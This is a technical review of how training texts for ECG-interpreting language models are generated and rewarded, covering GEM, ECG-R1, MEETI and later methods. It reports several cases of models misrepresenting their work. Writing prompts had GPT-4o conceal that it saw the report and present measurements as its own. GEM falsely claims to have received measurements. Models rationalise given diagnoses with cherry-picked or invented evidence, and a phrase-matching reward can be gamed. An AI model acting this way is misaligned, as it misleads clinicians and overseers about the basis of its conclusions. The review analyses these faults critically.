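Lan and colleagues say that PULSE's data contains false explanations because the model that wrote them had too little reference information. For ECG-Grounding, GEM's set of about 30,000 examples from MIMIC-IV-ECG, they gave GPT-4o the report together with FeatureDB's beat-by-beat measurements from all 12 leads. Their prompt template, called the diagnosis guider, lists what to examine in each lead. For instance, it tells GPT-4o to use the P wave in lead II to assess the atria and the PR interval to look for conduction delays. The template gives no numerical limits, so GPT-4o had to supply the criteria from what it had learned in training.

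The template also requires GPT-4o to follow the report when the measurements show an abnormality that the report omits. This lets GPT-4o ignore FeatureDB's mistakes, such as listing PR intervals in atrial fibrillation, but it also keeps real abnormalities out of the explanations when the reporting clinician missed them or thought them too minor to mention.

Further rules require GPT-4o to present the measurements as its own and not to reveal that it has seen a report. GEM has learned to make a similar false claim. All six of its answers that Lan and colleagues print begin by referring to "the provided ECG image and computed measurements", although GEM receives no measurements when it answers.

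Zhang and colleagues built MEETI on a much larger scale from the same inputs, with GPT-4o again writing from the report and FeatureDB's values. It covers 784,680 recordings from 160,597 patients. MEETI's main advantage is that it publishes the signal, image, measurements, report and generated text under one identifier, so a user can check whether a PR interval of 220 ms cited for lead II matches the value FeatureDB returned. ECGInstruct does not allow this check because the model that wrote its text had no measurements.

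Zhang and colleagues also propose the GPT-4o texts as a benchmark for future AI reporting. A model would then score well for matching those texts, even where they are wrong.

### The ECG-R1 corpus: fixed limits and explicit exclusions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected in *ECG-R1* that ECG-Grounding relies on GPT-4o's memory for the diagnostic criteria. They cited a text that confuses low voltage in the limb leads with the criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy (thickening of the heart muscle), which are based on high voltage.

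Their own corpus has 30,000 examples and uses the same recordings as ECG-Grounding and the same kind of FeatureDB measurements. The writing model is DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and its prompt contains a protocol adapted from a chapter of the textbook *ECG from Basics to Essentials*. The protocol has five phases:

1. technical quality, heart rate and rhythm
2. conduction, axis and intervals
3. hypertrophy and voltage
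4. ischaemia (poor blood supply), heart attack and conditions that resemble them
5. electrolytes and the QT interval

DeepSeek writes one paragraph for each phase and a sixth that draws the conclusion, followed by a short summary and a list of diagnoses.

The prompt gives numerical limits, such as 200 ms for the PR interval, 120 ms for a wide QRS complex and 440 ms for the corrected QT interval. Anyone can use these fixed limits to check whether a cited value is sufficient by the corpus's own standard. The choice of limit can still change the result, since a corrected QT of 445 ms in a man is abnormal here but normal by the usual 450 ms limit.

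DeepSeek must also rule out mimics, conditions that look similar on the trace. For example, the prompt notes that a narrow QRS complex rules out ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. Stating exclusions can supply evidence that a measurement alone lacks, but the exclusions must be valid. In three of the four published test cases, the trained ECG-R1 model treats a normal PR interval as ruling out AV block. A normal PR interval excludes only first-degree block, because the conducted beats in second-degree block can have one too.

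Several parts of the protocol require facts that DeepSeek does not have. FeatureDB does not measure baseline stability, Q-wave width or ST-segment height. The prompt describes the ECG image as a placeholder and forbids DeepSeek to mention that the image is missing. To complete the template, DeepSeek has to infer these findings from the report or assume they are normal.

The prompt takes the final list of diagnoses from the report, which serves as the answer key. Jin and colleagues say that their corpus shows abnormalities the report missed, such as a prolonged QT interval. An example could therefore describe a prolonged QT interval in the fifth step but omit it from the diagnoses, which would train the student to leave its own findings out of the diagnoses.

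### ECG-QA-CoT: rationales for known answers

ECG-QA-CoT, the ECG training set for the time-series language model OpenTSLM, starts from question-answer pairs instead of reports. The pairs come from ECG-QA, a question set that other researchers built on PTB-XL. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a rationale that ends in the known answer.

A question-answer pair usually concerns one finding, so the rationale can address a single criterion rather than describe all 12 leads. For "Does this ECG show first-degree AV block?", a good rationale would give the PR interval, compare it with 200 ms and answer yes or no. The pair supplies only the yes or no, so the PR interval has to come from the recording. A rationale that just calls the interval "prolonged" restates the answer without giving evidence for it.

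| Corpus | Writing model | What fixes the diagnosis | Text it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGInstruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Report, with no measurements | Questions with answers, dialogues, expanded reports |
| ECG-Grounding | GPT-4o | Report, alongside FeatureDB values | One paragraph of up to 300 words |
| MEETI | GPT-4o | Report, alongside FeatureDB values | An interpretation stored with its measurements |
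| ECG-R1 corpus | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Report, alongside FeatureDB values and fixed limits | Six reasoning steps, a summary and a list of diagnoses |
| ECG-QA-CoT | GPT-4o | Correct answer to a question | A rationale ending in that answer |

### One recording, from numbers to text

In one of Lan and colleagues' published examples, the report is "Sinus rhythm; Right bundle branch block; Abnormal ECG". In right bundle branch block, the signal reaches the right ventricle late. The usual criteria are a QRS complex longer than 120 ms and an rSR′ pattern in V1, which is a small upward deflection, a downward one, then a second upward one.

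FeatureDB first measures the recording. From ten seconds of this patient's ECG, at 73 beats per minute, it returns about 2,000 values, including about 12 QRS durations for lead I alone.

The developers then insert the eight-word report and these values into the template. The template instructs GPT-4o to analyse an ECG image, but GPT-4o probably never received the trace, because the template has slots only for the report and the measurements, and the paper's formula gives the prompt as GPT-4o's only input.

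It returned a paragraph that cites three numbers and concludes that the diagnosis is right bundle branch block. Comparing its main statements with FeatureDB's list of features shows where each could have come from.

| Statement in the text | Possible source | Supports the block? |
|---|---|---|
| QRS of about 134 ms in lead I | FeatureDB | Yes, it exceeds 120 ms |
| RsR′ pattern in V1 | Not a FeatureDB feature | Yes, if present |
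| QRS peak of 2.463 mV in lead I | FeatureDB | No |
| Upward-sloping ST segments in V1 to V3 | FeatureDB | No |
| Rightward axis | Neither FeatureDB's features nor the report | No |
| Heart rate of about 73 beats per minute | FeatureDB | No |

The 134 ms is the kind of evidence the recipe should produce, because it comes from this recording and meets a criterion. The pattern in V1 is more specific evidence, but it has no measured source, since FeatureDB records only the height and duration of the QRS complex and not its shape. GPT-4o could name the pattern because the report gave the diagnosis and the template mentions this pattern under V1. The statement is probably true, since most recordings with this diagnosis show the pattern, but it is a prediction from the label.

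GPT-4o wrote that the 2.463 mV peak "might suggest normal conduction patterns". This peak is almost 25 mm high at the standard scale, and the protocol in the ECG-R1 prompt lists an R wave over 15 mm in lead I as a sign of left ventricular hypertrophy. If the value is correct and refers to the R wave, it points to an abnormality that the report does not mention, yet GPT-4o presented the value as reassuring.

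A tall upward QRS complex in lead I would also contradict the rightward axis, which requires the complex in that lead to be mainly negative. The text calls a rightward axis a hallmark of right bundle branch block, but the ECG-R1 protocol does not list the block among the causes of right axis deviation.

### When the writer knows the diagnosis

All these methods use label-conditioned rationalisation, in which the writing model receives the diagnosis and then writes reasons for it. This keeps the diagnosis in the training text consistent with a human or established label, even when the writing model could not have read the ECG itself. The main objection is that the writing model can select or distort evidence to fit the diagnosis, and a student model trained on the resulting text may learn to repeat the evidence that goes with each diagnosis.

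In another of Lan and colleagues' target answers, GPT-4o supports the report's diagnosis of left atrial enlargement with P waves of 92 to 104 ms in lead II. The ECG-R1 protocol requires a notched P wave over 120 ms in that lead, or a deep negative end to the P wave in V1. The durations are normal by that standard, so they don't support the diagnosis even if they are accurate. The answer also cites tall P waves, but the protocol associates those with the right atrium.

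The writing model can hedge when it lacks a measurement. For a patient whose report mentions ST-T changes in the anterior leads, GPT-4o cited "significant ST elevation or depression", which are opposite findings. FeatureDB supplies no ST height, and the report did not give the direction of the ST shift.

A writer working from measurements can also choose which ones to quote. A recording with ten beats gives 120 PR intervals across 12 leads. Suppose the true interval is 180 ms and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 ms, about the size estimated for single beats in single leads. Roughly 9% of the values, or 11 of the 120, would then exceed 200 ms. A writer looking for first-degree AV block could quote one of them without inventing anything. GEM's answers cite extremes in two cases that Jin and colleagues print, supporting a bundle branch block with QRS durations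 of "up to" 150 and 158 ms. ECG-R1 gives durations of 120 and 120–130 ms for the same patients.

The training objective explains why recitation is a risk. Let $d$ be the diagnosis, $x$ the recording and $e$ the sentences of evidence. Once the student has worked out the diagnosis, the lowest average loss it can reach on the evidence is

$$H(e \mid d, x) = H(e \mid d) - I(e; x \mid d).$$

Here $H(e \mid d)$ is the uncertainty about the evidence given only the diagnosis, and $I(e; x \mid d)$ is how much seeing the recording reduces that uncertainty. If every text about right bundle branch block mentions an rSR′ pattern in V1, whatever V1 looks like, the second term is zero for that sentence, and examining V1 does not help the student predict it. QRS duration, however, varies among patients with the same diagnosis, so predicting it well requires some information from the recording.

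Parts of ECG-R1's four published answers look recited. Three begin with the same sentence, which states that the technical quality is good and that the electrodes are not swapped because the P waves are upright in lead I. The fourth patient has atrial fibrillation and therefore no P waves, but the answer still states that there is no sign of swapped electrodes, on the grounds that there are no P waves to assess.

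### How far measurements and thresholds answer the objection

The developers reply that their writing models work from measurements and, for ECG-R1, also from fixed limits. This improves on ECGInstruct. GPT-4o could not have taken the 134 ms in the bundle branch example from the report, and a writing model that applied the ECG-R1 limits would have rejected a P wave of 104 ms as evidence of left atrial enlargement.

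The reply is weakest when the measurements and the report conflict. Fan and colleagues found that, on single leads, applying the 200 ms limit to FeatureDB's PR intervals misses most cases of first-degree AV block. If the 12-lead measurements have a similar bias, DeepSeek will often have received a report of first-degree block alongside PR values that are mostly below the limit. It was told to respect the measurements, apply the limit and agree with the report, but in such a case it can't do all three. It could quote an unusually long beat, write "prolonged" without a number, or invent a value. Any of these responses would teach the student a wrong relationship between the interval and the diagnosis.

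Jin and colleagues compared the two corpora by training the same model on each. The version trained on their protocol texts scored higher on all seven measures. However, the judge was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had also written the protocol texts, so its scores may have favored its own style. The largest gain, from 63 to 84 points out of 100, was on a measure of how structured the clinical approach was, and a fixed six-step format would raise that score even if the evidence were no better. Diagnostic accuracy rose by five points, which is harder to attribute to format.

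The writing model got the diagnosis from the report, so measurements and limits cannot make the training text a faithful account of its reasoning. The student may or may not learn in training to rely on the cited evidence, so developers have to test whether it does.

### What cardiologists have checked

Lan and colleagues asked cardiologists to review GEM's answers alongside GPT-4o's target texts. The cardiologists marked statements that exceeded their expectations and statements they disagreed with. The paper presents six cases and concludes that GPT-4o "occasionally" departs from the cardiologists' reading. It gives no error rate, and six selected cases cannot be used to estimate one.

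In one disagreement, an omission from the report became a false claim. The patient's report reads only "Atrial fibrillation." GPT-4o's text states that the other deviations do not suggest ischaemia or infarction, but a cardiologist suspected ischaemia in the chest leads. A clinician who leaves ischaemia out of a report has not necessarily excluded it. This risk is greater with the ECG-R1 prompt because it requires DeepSeek to confirm or exclude a long list of conditions for every patient, whatever the report covers.

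Jin and colleagues had four cardiologists rate answers to 100 test cases. On freedom from medical errors, ECG-R1 averaged 4.34 out of 5 and GEM 3.89, where 4 means "mostly accurate". They credit ECG-R1's better training corpus, but the two models also differ in architecture and training. We can't tell from these scores how many of the 30,000 protocol texts contain an error, because the cardiologists rated the models' answers and not the training texts.

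MEETI's technical validation consists of measurement distributions and example records. The distributions can reveal implausible intervals but not whether GPT-4o interpreted an interval correctly.

### What to check before training

A builder can find many of these faults automatically, starting with wrong units. Heart rate in beats per minute multiplied by the average RR interval in milliseconds should be about 60,000. Zhang and colleagues say FeatureDB calculates heart rate from the RR intervals and the sampling rate. That calculation needs the sampling rate only if the intervals are counted in samples, which are 2 ms apart. MEETI's medians also suggest that they are. GEM appears to have learned to label these counts as milliseconds. In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, it reports a heart rate of 68 beats per minute and early beats after 238 and 241 ms. Intervals that short would correspond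 to about 250 beats per minute, while doubling them gives plausible intervals of 476 and 482 ms.

Next, a program should match every cited number to the corresponding measurement in the same lead. It should also compare the number with the median for that lead, to catch explanations that present one extreme beat as typical. It can then apply a fixed criterion to each finding, which would have flagged the 104 ms P wave.

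Statements without numbers need a different test. The builder can list the features that the measuring software does not supply, such as QRS shape, ST height and technical quality, and search the texts for claims about them. The builder then needs to either measure the feature or delete the claim. The KAIST pipeline, for example, measures ST height and the QRS axis, so it could support some of the claims that FeatureDB cannot.

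Recordings whose measurements contradict the report should go to a cardiologist or be left out, because a writing model instructed to agree with the report will hide the contradiction. Developers can measure how often this happens by giving the model deliberately wrong reports, such as reports of first-degree AV block for 200 recordings with normal PR intervals. A sound pipeline should flag the contradiction or at least fail to find support for the diagnosis. If it instead produces 200 confident explanations, the explanations it writes for correct diagnoses can't be treated as evidence for them either.

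Finally, cardiologists should read a random sample of the texts alongside the recordings and count errors of accuracy separately from errors of sufficiency. If they find 30 faulty texts among 300, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% margin of roughly 3.4 percentage points. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 300 faulty texts in a corpus of 30,000. Rare diagnoses need separate samples, because a random 300 may include only one or two of each.

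## Training a model to cite measured evidence

A student model can learn to imitate a training text that cites a PR interval of 220 ms without learning to measure the interval. Whether it learns to measure depends partly on how much timing information the encoder preserves, which parts of the model the developers train, and what they reward.

### GEM: two encoders and a shared projector

Lan and colleagues set out GEM's path from recording to language model in a few equations. ECG-CoCa turns the signal $x_{ts}$ into $n_s$ vectors of length $d_s$, and CLIP turns the picture $x_{img}$ into $n_m$ vectors of length $d_m$:

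$$\mathbf{e}_{ts}=E_{ts}(x_{ts})\in\mathbb{R}^{n_s\times d_s},\qquad \mathbf{e}_{img}=E_{img}(x_{img})\in\mathbb{R}^{n_m\times d_m}.$$

The first projector, $\mathrm{MLP}_{ts}$, brings the signal vectors to the image length, and the shared one, $\mathrm{MLP}$, prepares both kinds for the language model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{ts}=\mathrm{MLP}_{ts}(\mathbf{e}_{ts})\in\mathbb{R}^{n_s\times d_m},\qquad \mathbf{h}_{ts}=\mathrm{MLP}(\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{ts}),\qquad \mathbf{h}_{img}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{e}_{img}).$$

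The last two equations use the same MLP with the same weights, so the signal passes through a network that must also work for images.

Developers of multimodal models usually train a projector on short captions first, then fine-tune the language model on longer answers. Lan and colleagues instead trained both projectors and the language model together, in a single pass over the data, and left the encoders frozen. Only about one training example in 40 came from ECG-Grounding, the set written with measurements, and the rest came from ECGInstruct.

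Training the rest of the model can't recover information that the frozen encoders discard. If ECG-CoCa produces the same vectors for PR intervals of 220 ms and 240 ms, no projector or language model can distinguish them. Contrastive training taught ECG-CoCa to match each recording to its own report and not to other patients' reports. A report that reads "first-degree AV block" separates long PR intervals from normal ones, but not 220 ms from 240 ms. This training therefore favors preserving the category much more than the exact interval. The vectors may still retain some timing information, which a developer could test by training a small regression model to predict the PR interval from them.

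### Other routes from signal to text

Jin and colleagues kept ECG-CoCa for ECG-R1 but replaced the rest with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that has its own image encoder. They gave each input a separate projector:

$$\mathbf{z}^{T}=\mathrm{Proj}_T(\mathbf{e}^{T}),\qquad \mathbf{z}^{I}=\mathrm{Proj}_I(\mathbf{e}^{I}),$$

where $T$ stands for the time series and $I$ for the image. They also added a marker to the prompt that shows where the signal vectors go, ahead of the image. In GEM, the signal vectors share the image's place in the prompt, which makes it awkward to supply a signal without a picture. Jin and colleagues argue that GEM's shared projector is also a bottleneck, because one network has to compromise between two unlike inputs. Their encoders are frozen too, so separate projectors can pass on only the timing that ECG-CoCa has kept.

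*OpenTSLM* (2025) drops the ECG image and gives a language model only the signal. Its two designs, SoftPrompt and Flamingo, are both built on Llama and Gemma models. SoftPrompt places the signal's vectors in the same sequence as the words, much as GEM does. Flamingo keeps them outside that sequence and connects them to the language model through cross-attention, which lets each word draw on the relevant parts of the signal. The project also covers sleep staging from brain recordings and activity recognition from motion sensors. Some versions use Chronos-2, a general time-series model, as the encoder, and others train an encoder from scratch. An encoder trained from scratch on ECG explanations can at least learn to preserve the intervals they mention, if predicting the text requires it.

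Models can be taught timing more directly with questions that ask for times. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained *anyECG-chat* on about 150,000 questions about where an abnormality occurs, with answers such as "1.9s-3.1s". They trained the ECG encoder along with the rest of the model when they introduced these questions, so errors in the times could change how the model processes the signal. This is closer to measurement than imitating a report is, although the example answer is given to a tenth of a second, which is half the upper limit of a normal PR interval.

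Their preprocessing also limits what the model can cite. They rescale every lead to the range −1 to 1, so R waves of 0.8 mV and 2.4 mV can have the same height in the encoder's input. Rescaling preserves relative heights within a lead, but it leaves the model no basis for reporting a voltage in millivolts or applying a voltage criterion for hypertrophy.

### Training with an input missing

A clinic may have only the signal or only a printout. Jin and colleagues prepared ECG-R1 for this with Interleaved Modality Dropout, which changes the input at random during training. With probability $p_d=0.5$ it removes either the signal or the image, each equally often. When it keeps both, it swaps their order with probability $p_s=0.1$. The model therefore trains on four kinds of input:

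| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Signal only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Both, usual order | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Both, swapped order | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

Let $R_\tau$ be the average training loss on input type $\tau$, and let $R_q$ be the average over the mixture in the table. Jin and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst input type, $R_{\max}$, satisfies

$$R_{\max}\le \frac{R_q}{\alpha},$$

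where $\alpha$ is the probability of the rarest input type.

The mixture loss includes the worst type's loss multiplied by that type's probability, which is at least $\alpha$, and no other term is negative. So $R_q\ge\alpha R_{\max}$.

With the paper's settings, $\alpha$ is the smallest of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.45, which is 0.05, so the worst-case loss can be up to 20 times the mixture loss. This guarantee is weak because the swapped order is rare. A missing image has probability 0.25, so the same argument gives it a factor of 4. Setting $p_s$ to 0.5 would make all four input types equally likely and give each a factor of 4, the best possible with four types.

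The method works much better in practice than the bound requires. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that a language-model judge accepted.

| Training | Signal and image | Signal only |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 81.99 | 36.77 |
| With dropout | 80.29 | 77.91 |

Dropout lowers the score by 1.7 points when both inputs are present and raises it by 41 when the image is missing. The model trained without dropout scored only 36.77 on the signal alone, although every training example had included the signal. It may have learned to diagnose mainly from the image, or the absence of the usual image vectors may have disrupted it. In either case, supplying a signal with 2 ms timing did not ensure that the model could use it. GEM also got worse without its image, losing up to 28% of its diagnosis score, which would take it from 74.7 to about 54.

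### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits a loss that measures how well the model predicts the training text. If that text gives the same evidence for every patient with a given diagnosis, a model can reproduce it equally well from the signal, the image or both. The bound would hold even if the evidence was inaccurate for most patients.

Jin and colleagues also prove a result about consistency between the two inputs. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to answers when it sees only the image with those when it sees only the signal. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then

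$$\mathcal{F}\le\Delta_{\text{view}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_I/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T/2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the amounts by which the model's loss on each input exceeds the lowest possible loss, and $\Delta_{\text{view}}$ is the difference that would remain for a perfect model. Jin and colleagues treat $\Delta_{\text{view}}$ as negligible because the image is drawn from the signal. This is reasonable for most diagnoses, but less so for measuring an exact interval if an encoder shrinks the image.

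The bound also quickly becomes uninformative for long answers. Each loss is summed over the whole answer, and if each total exceeds its minimum by 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, which rules nothing out. In a 500-token answer, this happens with an average excess of 0.001 per token.

Dropout raised the measured consistency between the interpretation ECG-R1 wrote from the signal and the one it wrote from the image. Their BLEU-4 score, which measures shared short phrases, was 0.54 without dropout and 0.69 with it. But the model writes every answer in the same six steps and repeats some sentences almost word for word across patients, which raises the score even when the measurements differ. Comparing answers for different patients would show how much of the 0.69 comes from this format. A high score also doesn't show that the measurements are correct, because both answers can give the same wrong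 PR interval.

### Rewarding evidence phrases

So far the model has learned by imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Other developers had mostly rewarded the final answer and its format, without scoring the reasoning that led to the answer.

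They took the 500 most frequent report texts in their corpus and kept up to ten recordings for each, 3,948 in total. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had also written the training texts, then extracted key evidence from each of the six steps in the reference text. It kept at most three phrases per step, or 18 per recording, with at most six words in each, and prioritized negative findings and explicit descriptions of abnormalities.

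Let $\mathcal{E}_k$ be the phrases for step $k$ and $\tilde{y}^{(k)}$ the text the model writes at that step. The evidence reward is the average share of phrases found:

$$R_{\text{EDER}}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{|\mathrm{match}(\mathcal{E}_k,\tilde{y}^{(k)})|}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}.$$

The accuracy reward divides the number of diagnoses that the model's list and the reference list share by the number that appear in either:

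$$R_{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{|\hat{S}\cap S^\star|}{|\hat{S}\cup S^\star|},$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the model's set of diagnoses and $S^\star$ the reference set. The total is

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda R_{\text{EDER}},$$

with $\lambda=1$. The format reward is 1 if the answer contains a non-empty reasoning section and 0 otherwise, so the highest possible total is 3.

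In an invented example, a patient's reference diagnoses are sinus rhythm and first-degree AV block. The model names both and adds left axis deviation. Its reasoning matches the phrases as follows.

| Step | Reference phrases | The model's text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and rhythm | "regular rhythm"; "upright P waves" | contains both | 2/2 |
| Conduction | "prolonged PR interval"; "PR 220 ms"; "narrow QRS complex" | "prolonged PR interval, PR 218 ms, narrow QRS complex" | 2/3 |
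| Hypertrophy | "no ventricular hypertrophy" | contains it | 1/1 |
| Ischaemia | "no ST elevation"; "no pathological Q waves" | contains the first | 1/2 |
| QT interval | "normal QTc" | "QTc within normal limits" | 0/1 |
| Conclusion | "first-degree AV block"; "no dropped beats" | contains the first | 1/2 |

The six scores add up to 3.667, which gives an evidence reward of 0.611. The two lists share two diagnoses out of three, for an accuracy reward of 0.667. Adding the format reward of 1 gives a total reward of 2.278.

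The model loses a sixth of a point for writing "within normal limits" instead of "normal", although the two mean the same thing. It loses only an eighteenth of a point for a wrong PR interval, and the penalty would be the same for 218 ms as for 420 ms.

### Agreement with a text, not with the waveform

The formula does not use the recording. The match counts reference phrases that appear in the model's text after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. If the PR interval is really 180 ms and the reference text wrongly gives 220 ms, the model receives a higher reward for repeating the error than for reporting the true value. As published, the rule would also match "prolonged PR interval" inside "no evidence of a prolonged PR interval", so the model would get credit for stating the opposite finding. Because the reward measures only how many reference phrases the model includes,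 false statements added to the reasoning do not lower the reward unless they also appear in the list of diagnoses.

There is still a reasonable case for the reward, because a model can reliably match a measured value that varies between patients only by getting some information from the recording. But DeepSeek favoured descriptions of abnormality when it selected the phrases, and "prolonged PR interval" fits every patient with first-degree block. A model that has settled on that diagnosis can be rewarded for including such phrases without looking at the waveform again.

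The training algorithm can also magnify small differences. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for all answers to the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers with the same diagnoses, three of which match "PR 220 ms" while the fourth has "PR 218 ms". The rewards differ by only 0.056, but after this scaling the three matching answers score about +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. The update pushes the model away from 218 ms, even though that value is well within measurement error. An answer with 420 ms would also have scored −1.73.

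During this stage, Jin and colleagues trained only the language model and froze the encoders and both projectors. The evidence reward could therefore change how the model uses and describes the signal vectors, but not how much timing information those vectors contain.

### Gains in diagnosis and gains in explanation

An ablation removes one component of a method and measures what changes. The table gives the judge's scores for ECG-R1 after imitation alone, and after reinforcement learning with and without the evidence reward.

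| Score | Imitation only | Without evidence reward | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy (%) | 79.33 | 79.96 | 80.29 |
| Analysis completeness | 6.36 | 5.94 | 6.51 |
| Analysis relevance | 4.58 | 4.30 | 4.74 |
| Lead evidence validity | 5.53 | 4.72 | 5.81 |
| ECG feature grounding (0–100) | 79.92 | 78.53 | 80.57 |
| Evidence-based reasoning (0–100) | 78.08 | 78.14 | 79.08 |

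The evidence reward raises diagnosis accuracy by a third of a point, too little to be a clear gain on 2,381 test recordings. It helps the explanations more, mainly by keeping their scores from falling. Reinforcement learning without it made the answers shorter and lowered four of the five explanation scores below those of the model trained by imitation alone. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is as easy to get with a short answer as with a long one. With the evidence reward, the answers kept their length and the scores ended slightly above those of the imitation-trained model. Feature grounding improved by 0.65 points over imitation, but by only 0.22 when a second judge, GLM-5, rescored the answers.

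Comparing PULSE with the version of GEM that Lan and colleagues built on top of it helps show what the training data contributes. GEM adds the signal encoder and the grounding data. The last two columns show variants that Lan and colleagues trained to test the inputs. All values are F1 scores or accuracies for naming abnormalities, in percent.

| Test set | PULSE (image) | GEM built on PULSE | Signal-only variant | Signal-and-image variant |
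|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 74.8 | 75.8 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| CODE-15% | 85.4 | 86.4 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| CPSC2018 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| CSN | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| G12EC | 78.2 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 81.1 |

GEM improves on PULSE by 1 to 3.5 points here. Its feature grounding score, assigned by GPT-4o, rises from 50 to 75, and its evidence-based reasoning score rises from 52 to 75. GEM's gains are therefore mostly in its explanations. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the grounding data, because GEM also added a signal encoder. A clean test would train one architecture twice, once with the 30,000 grounded examples and once with 30,000 ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues came closest to this test when they replaced ECG-Grounding with their own corpus, but both corpora contain measurements.

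Lan and colleagues conclude from the two variants that using both inputs is critical. Their results support this on PTB-XL and CODE-15%, but the signal-only variant did better on the other three test sets. They do not explain how the signal-and-image variant differs from GEM, which also takes both inputs. The best evidence on image-only input comes from ECG-R1, which scored higher with either input missing than GEM did with both. For ECG-R1, then, the image and the signal are largely interchangeable for diagnosis, but they may not be for measuring a PR interval, which none of these ablations scored separately.

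ECG-R1's advantage over GEM is also mainly in explanation, where it leads by an average of 17.5 points across three scores. At naming abnormalities, it is ahead on three test sets and behind on two, including CPSC2018, where it scores 51.2 to GEM's 61.1. Jin and colleagues call its 90.4 on CSN a new best result, but Lan and colleagues had reported 92.6 for the version of GEM built on LLaVA, a general image model. Jin and colleagues compare ECG-R1 with the version built on PULSE.

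### Newer training methods

Reinforcement learning can improve diagnosis even when the reward doesn't check the evidence. In *Reasoning Before Diagnosis*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained CardioThink, a signal-reading model, with one reward for correct diagnoses and another for structure. The structure reward checks only that the tags are present and that the sections on rhythm, conduction, morphology and overall impression are not empty. A conduction section that says "No conduction abnormalities identified" therefore receives the full reward even when the PR interval is 300 ms.

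Reinforcement learning raised F1 scores on all six test tasks, by 0.7 to 5.8 points over imitation alone. Wu and colleagues also report that the reasoning became more clinically valid, though the reward did not depend on it. Better diagnoses after reinforcement learning therefore do not show that a model has learned to measure the waveform.

*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) makes the intervals easier to see by training on images with a fixed-scale grid and coloured P waves, QRS complexes and T waves. GPT-4o wrote a report for each of 719,828 recordings from machine measurements, without seeing the image. The developers then trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model. A numerical interval appears in 99.8% of the reports, and 98.9% identify a wave by its colour. These figures describe the training texts and don't measure how accurately the trained model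 cites evidence. The model also relies on the program that coloured the images to locate each wave. If the program colours a P wave from 40 ms too early, a model that reads the picture perfectly will report a PR interval 40 ms too long.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, use measurement to decide which training examples to keep. They measure a recording, edit its waveform to change one feature, and measure it again. If $f_k$ is the measured value of feature $k$, $S$ the original signal, $S'$ the edited one and $\Delta_k$ the requested change, the error is

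$$E_{\text{target}}=\left|\,[f_k(S')-f_k(S)]-\Delta_k\right|.$$

Suppose the request is to lengthen a PR interval from 160 ms to 220 ms, and the interval in the edited signal measures 214 ms. The error is 6 ms. A second check limits how far protected features, such as the QRS duration, may drift. If both errors are within tolerance and the other checks pass, a generator writes a question, an answer and an explanation from the new measurements. The example therefore cites the measured 214 ms rather than the requested 220 ms.

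Training on edited ECG recordings encourages a model to use the PR interval more strongly than training on reports does. In ordinary data, a long PR interval comes with other differences between patients, such as age or heart rate, and a model can use those instead. Editing a recording changes the interval but keeps the patient the same. If the training set contains both versions, with different answers, the model can't get both right without using something that the edit changed.

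In a run of 10,000 edits, the remeasured PR interval differed from its target by an average of 7.7 ms. The same kind of software was used to guide the edits and to check the results, so an error common to both steps could go unnoticed. Two physicians therefore reviewed 240 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated answer accuracy at 0.88 and support for the explanations at 0.76, so remeasuring the signals did not guarantee well-supported explanations.

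Wang and colleagues then trained the model by imitation on images of the accepted signals. Three rounds raised its average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks from 34.6% to 56.0%. They also compared two ways of training the first-round model further. Adding 10,000 questions written from unedited recordings raised a combined benchmark score by 1.05 points, and adding a mixture that included edited recordings raised it by 2.34. The edits seem to help, but the benchmarks grade only the chosen answer and don't check the millisecond values in the explanation. The baselines also need care, because Wang and colleagues give ECG-R1 an accuracy of 44.9% on CSN, about half the 90.4% that Jin and colleagues report, which suggests that the two groups tested it quite differently.

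### Rewards that test the evidence

Two methods from outside ECG analysis go further than matching phrases. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a model for electronic health records, lists its evidence separately from its reasoning. One part of its training loss measures how well the model predicts the correct answer from only the task prompt and the listed evidence, with the reasoning and the patient's record hidden. For an ECG, the model would have to predict "first-degree AV block" from "PR interval 220 ms, a QRS complex after every P wave". This tests something close to sufficiency, although it relies on the model's own predictions rather than textbook criteria. It does not test whether the evidence is accurate, since an invented PR interval of 220 ms would lead to the same prediction.

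*Evidence-RL* (2026), which deals with general images, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on $m$, a measure of how strongly the relevant region of the image supports that answer:

$$R_{\text{train}}=R_{\text{ans}}\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.20}\right)+0.10\,m.$$

A correct answer ($R_{\text{ans}}=1$) earns 0.90 if $m=0.2$, 0.50 if $m=0$ and 0.10 if $m=-0.2$. This encourages a model to rely on the right part of the image. On an ECG, that could be the stretch from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. But a model could rely on that stretch and still misstate its length.

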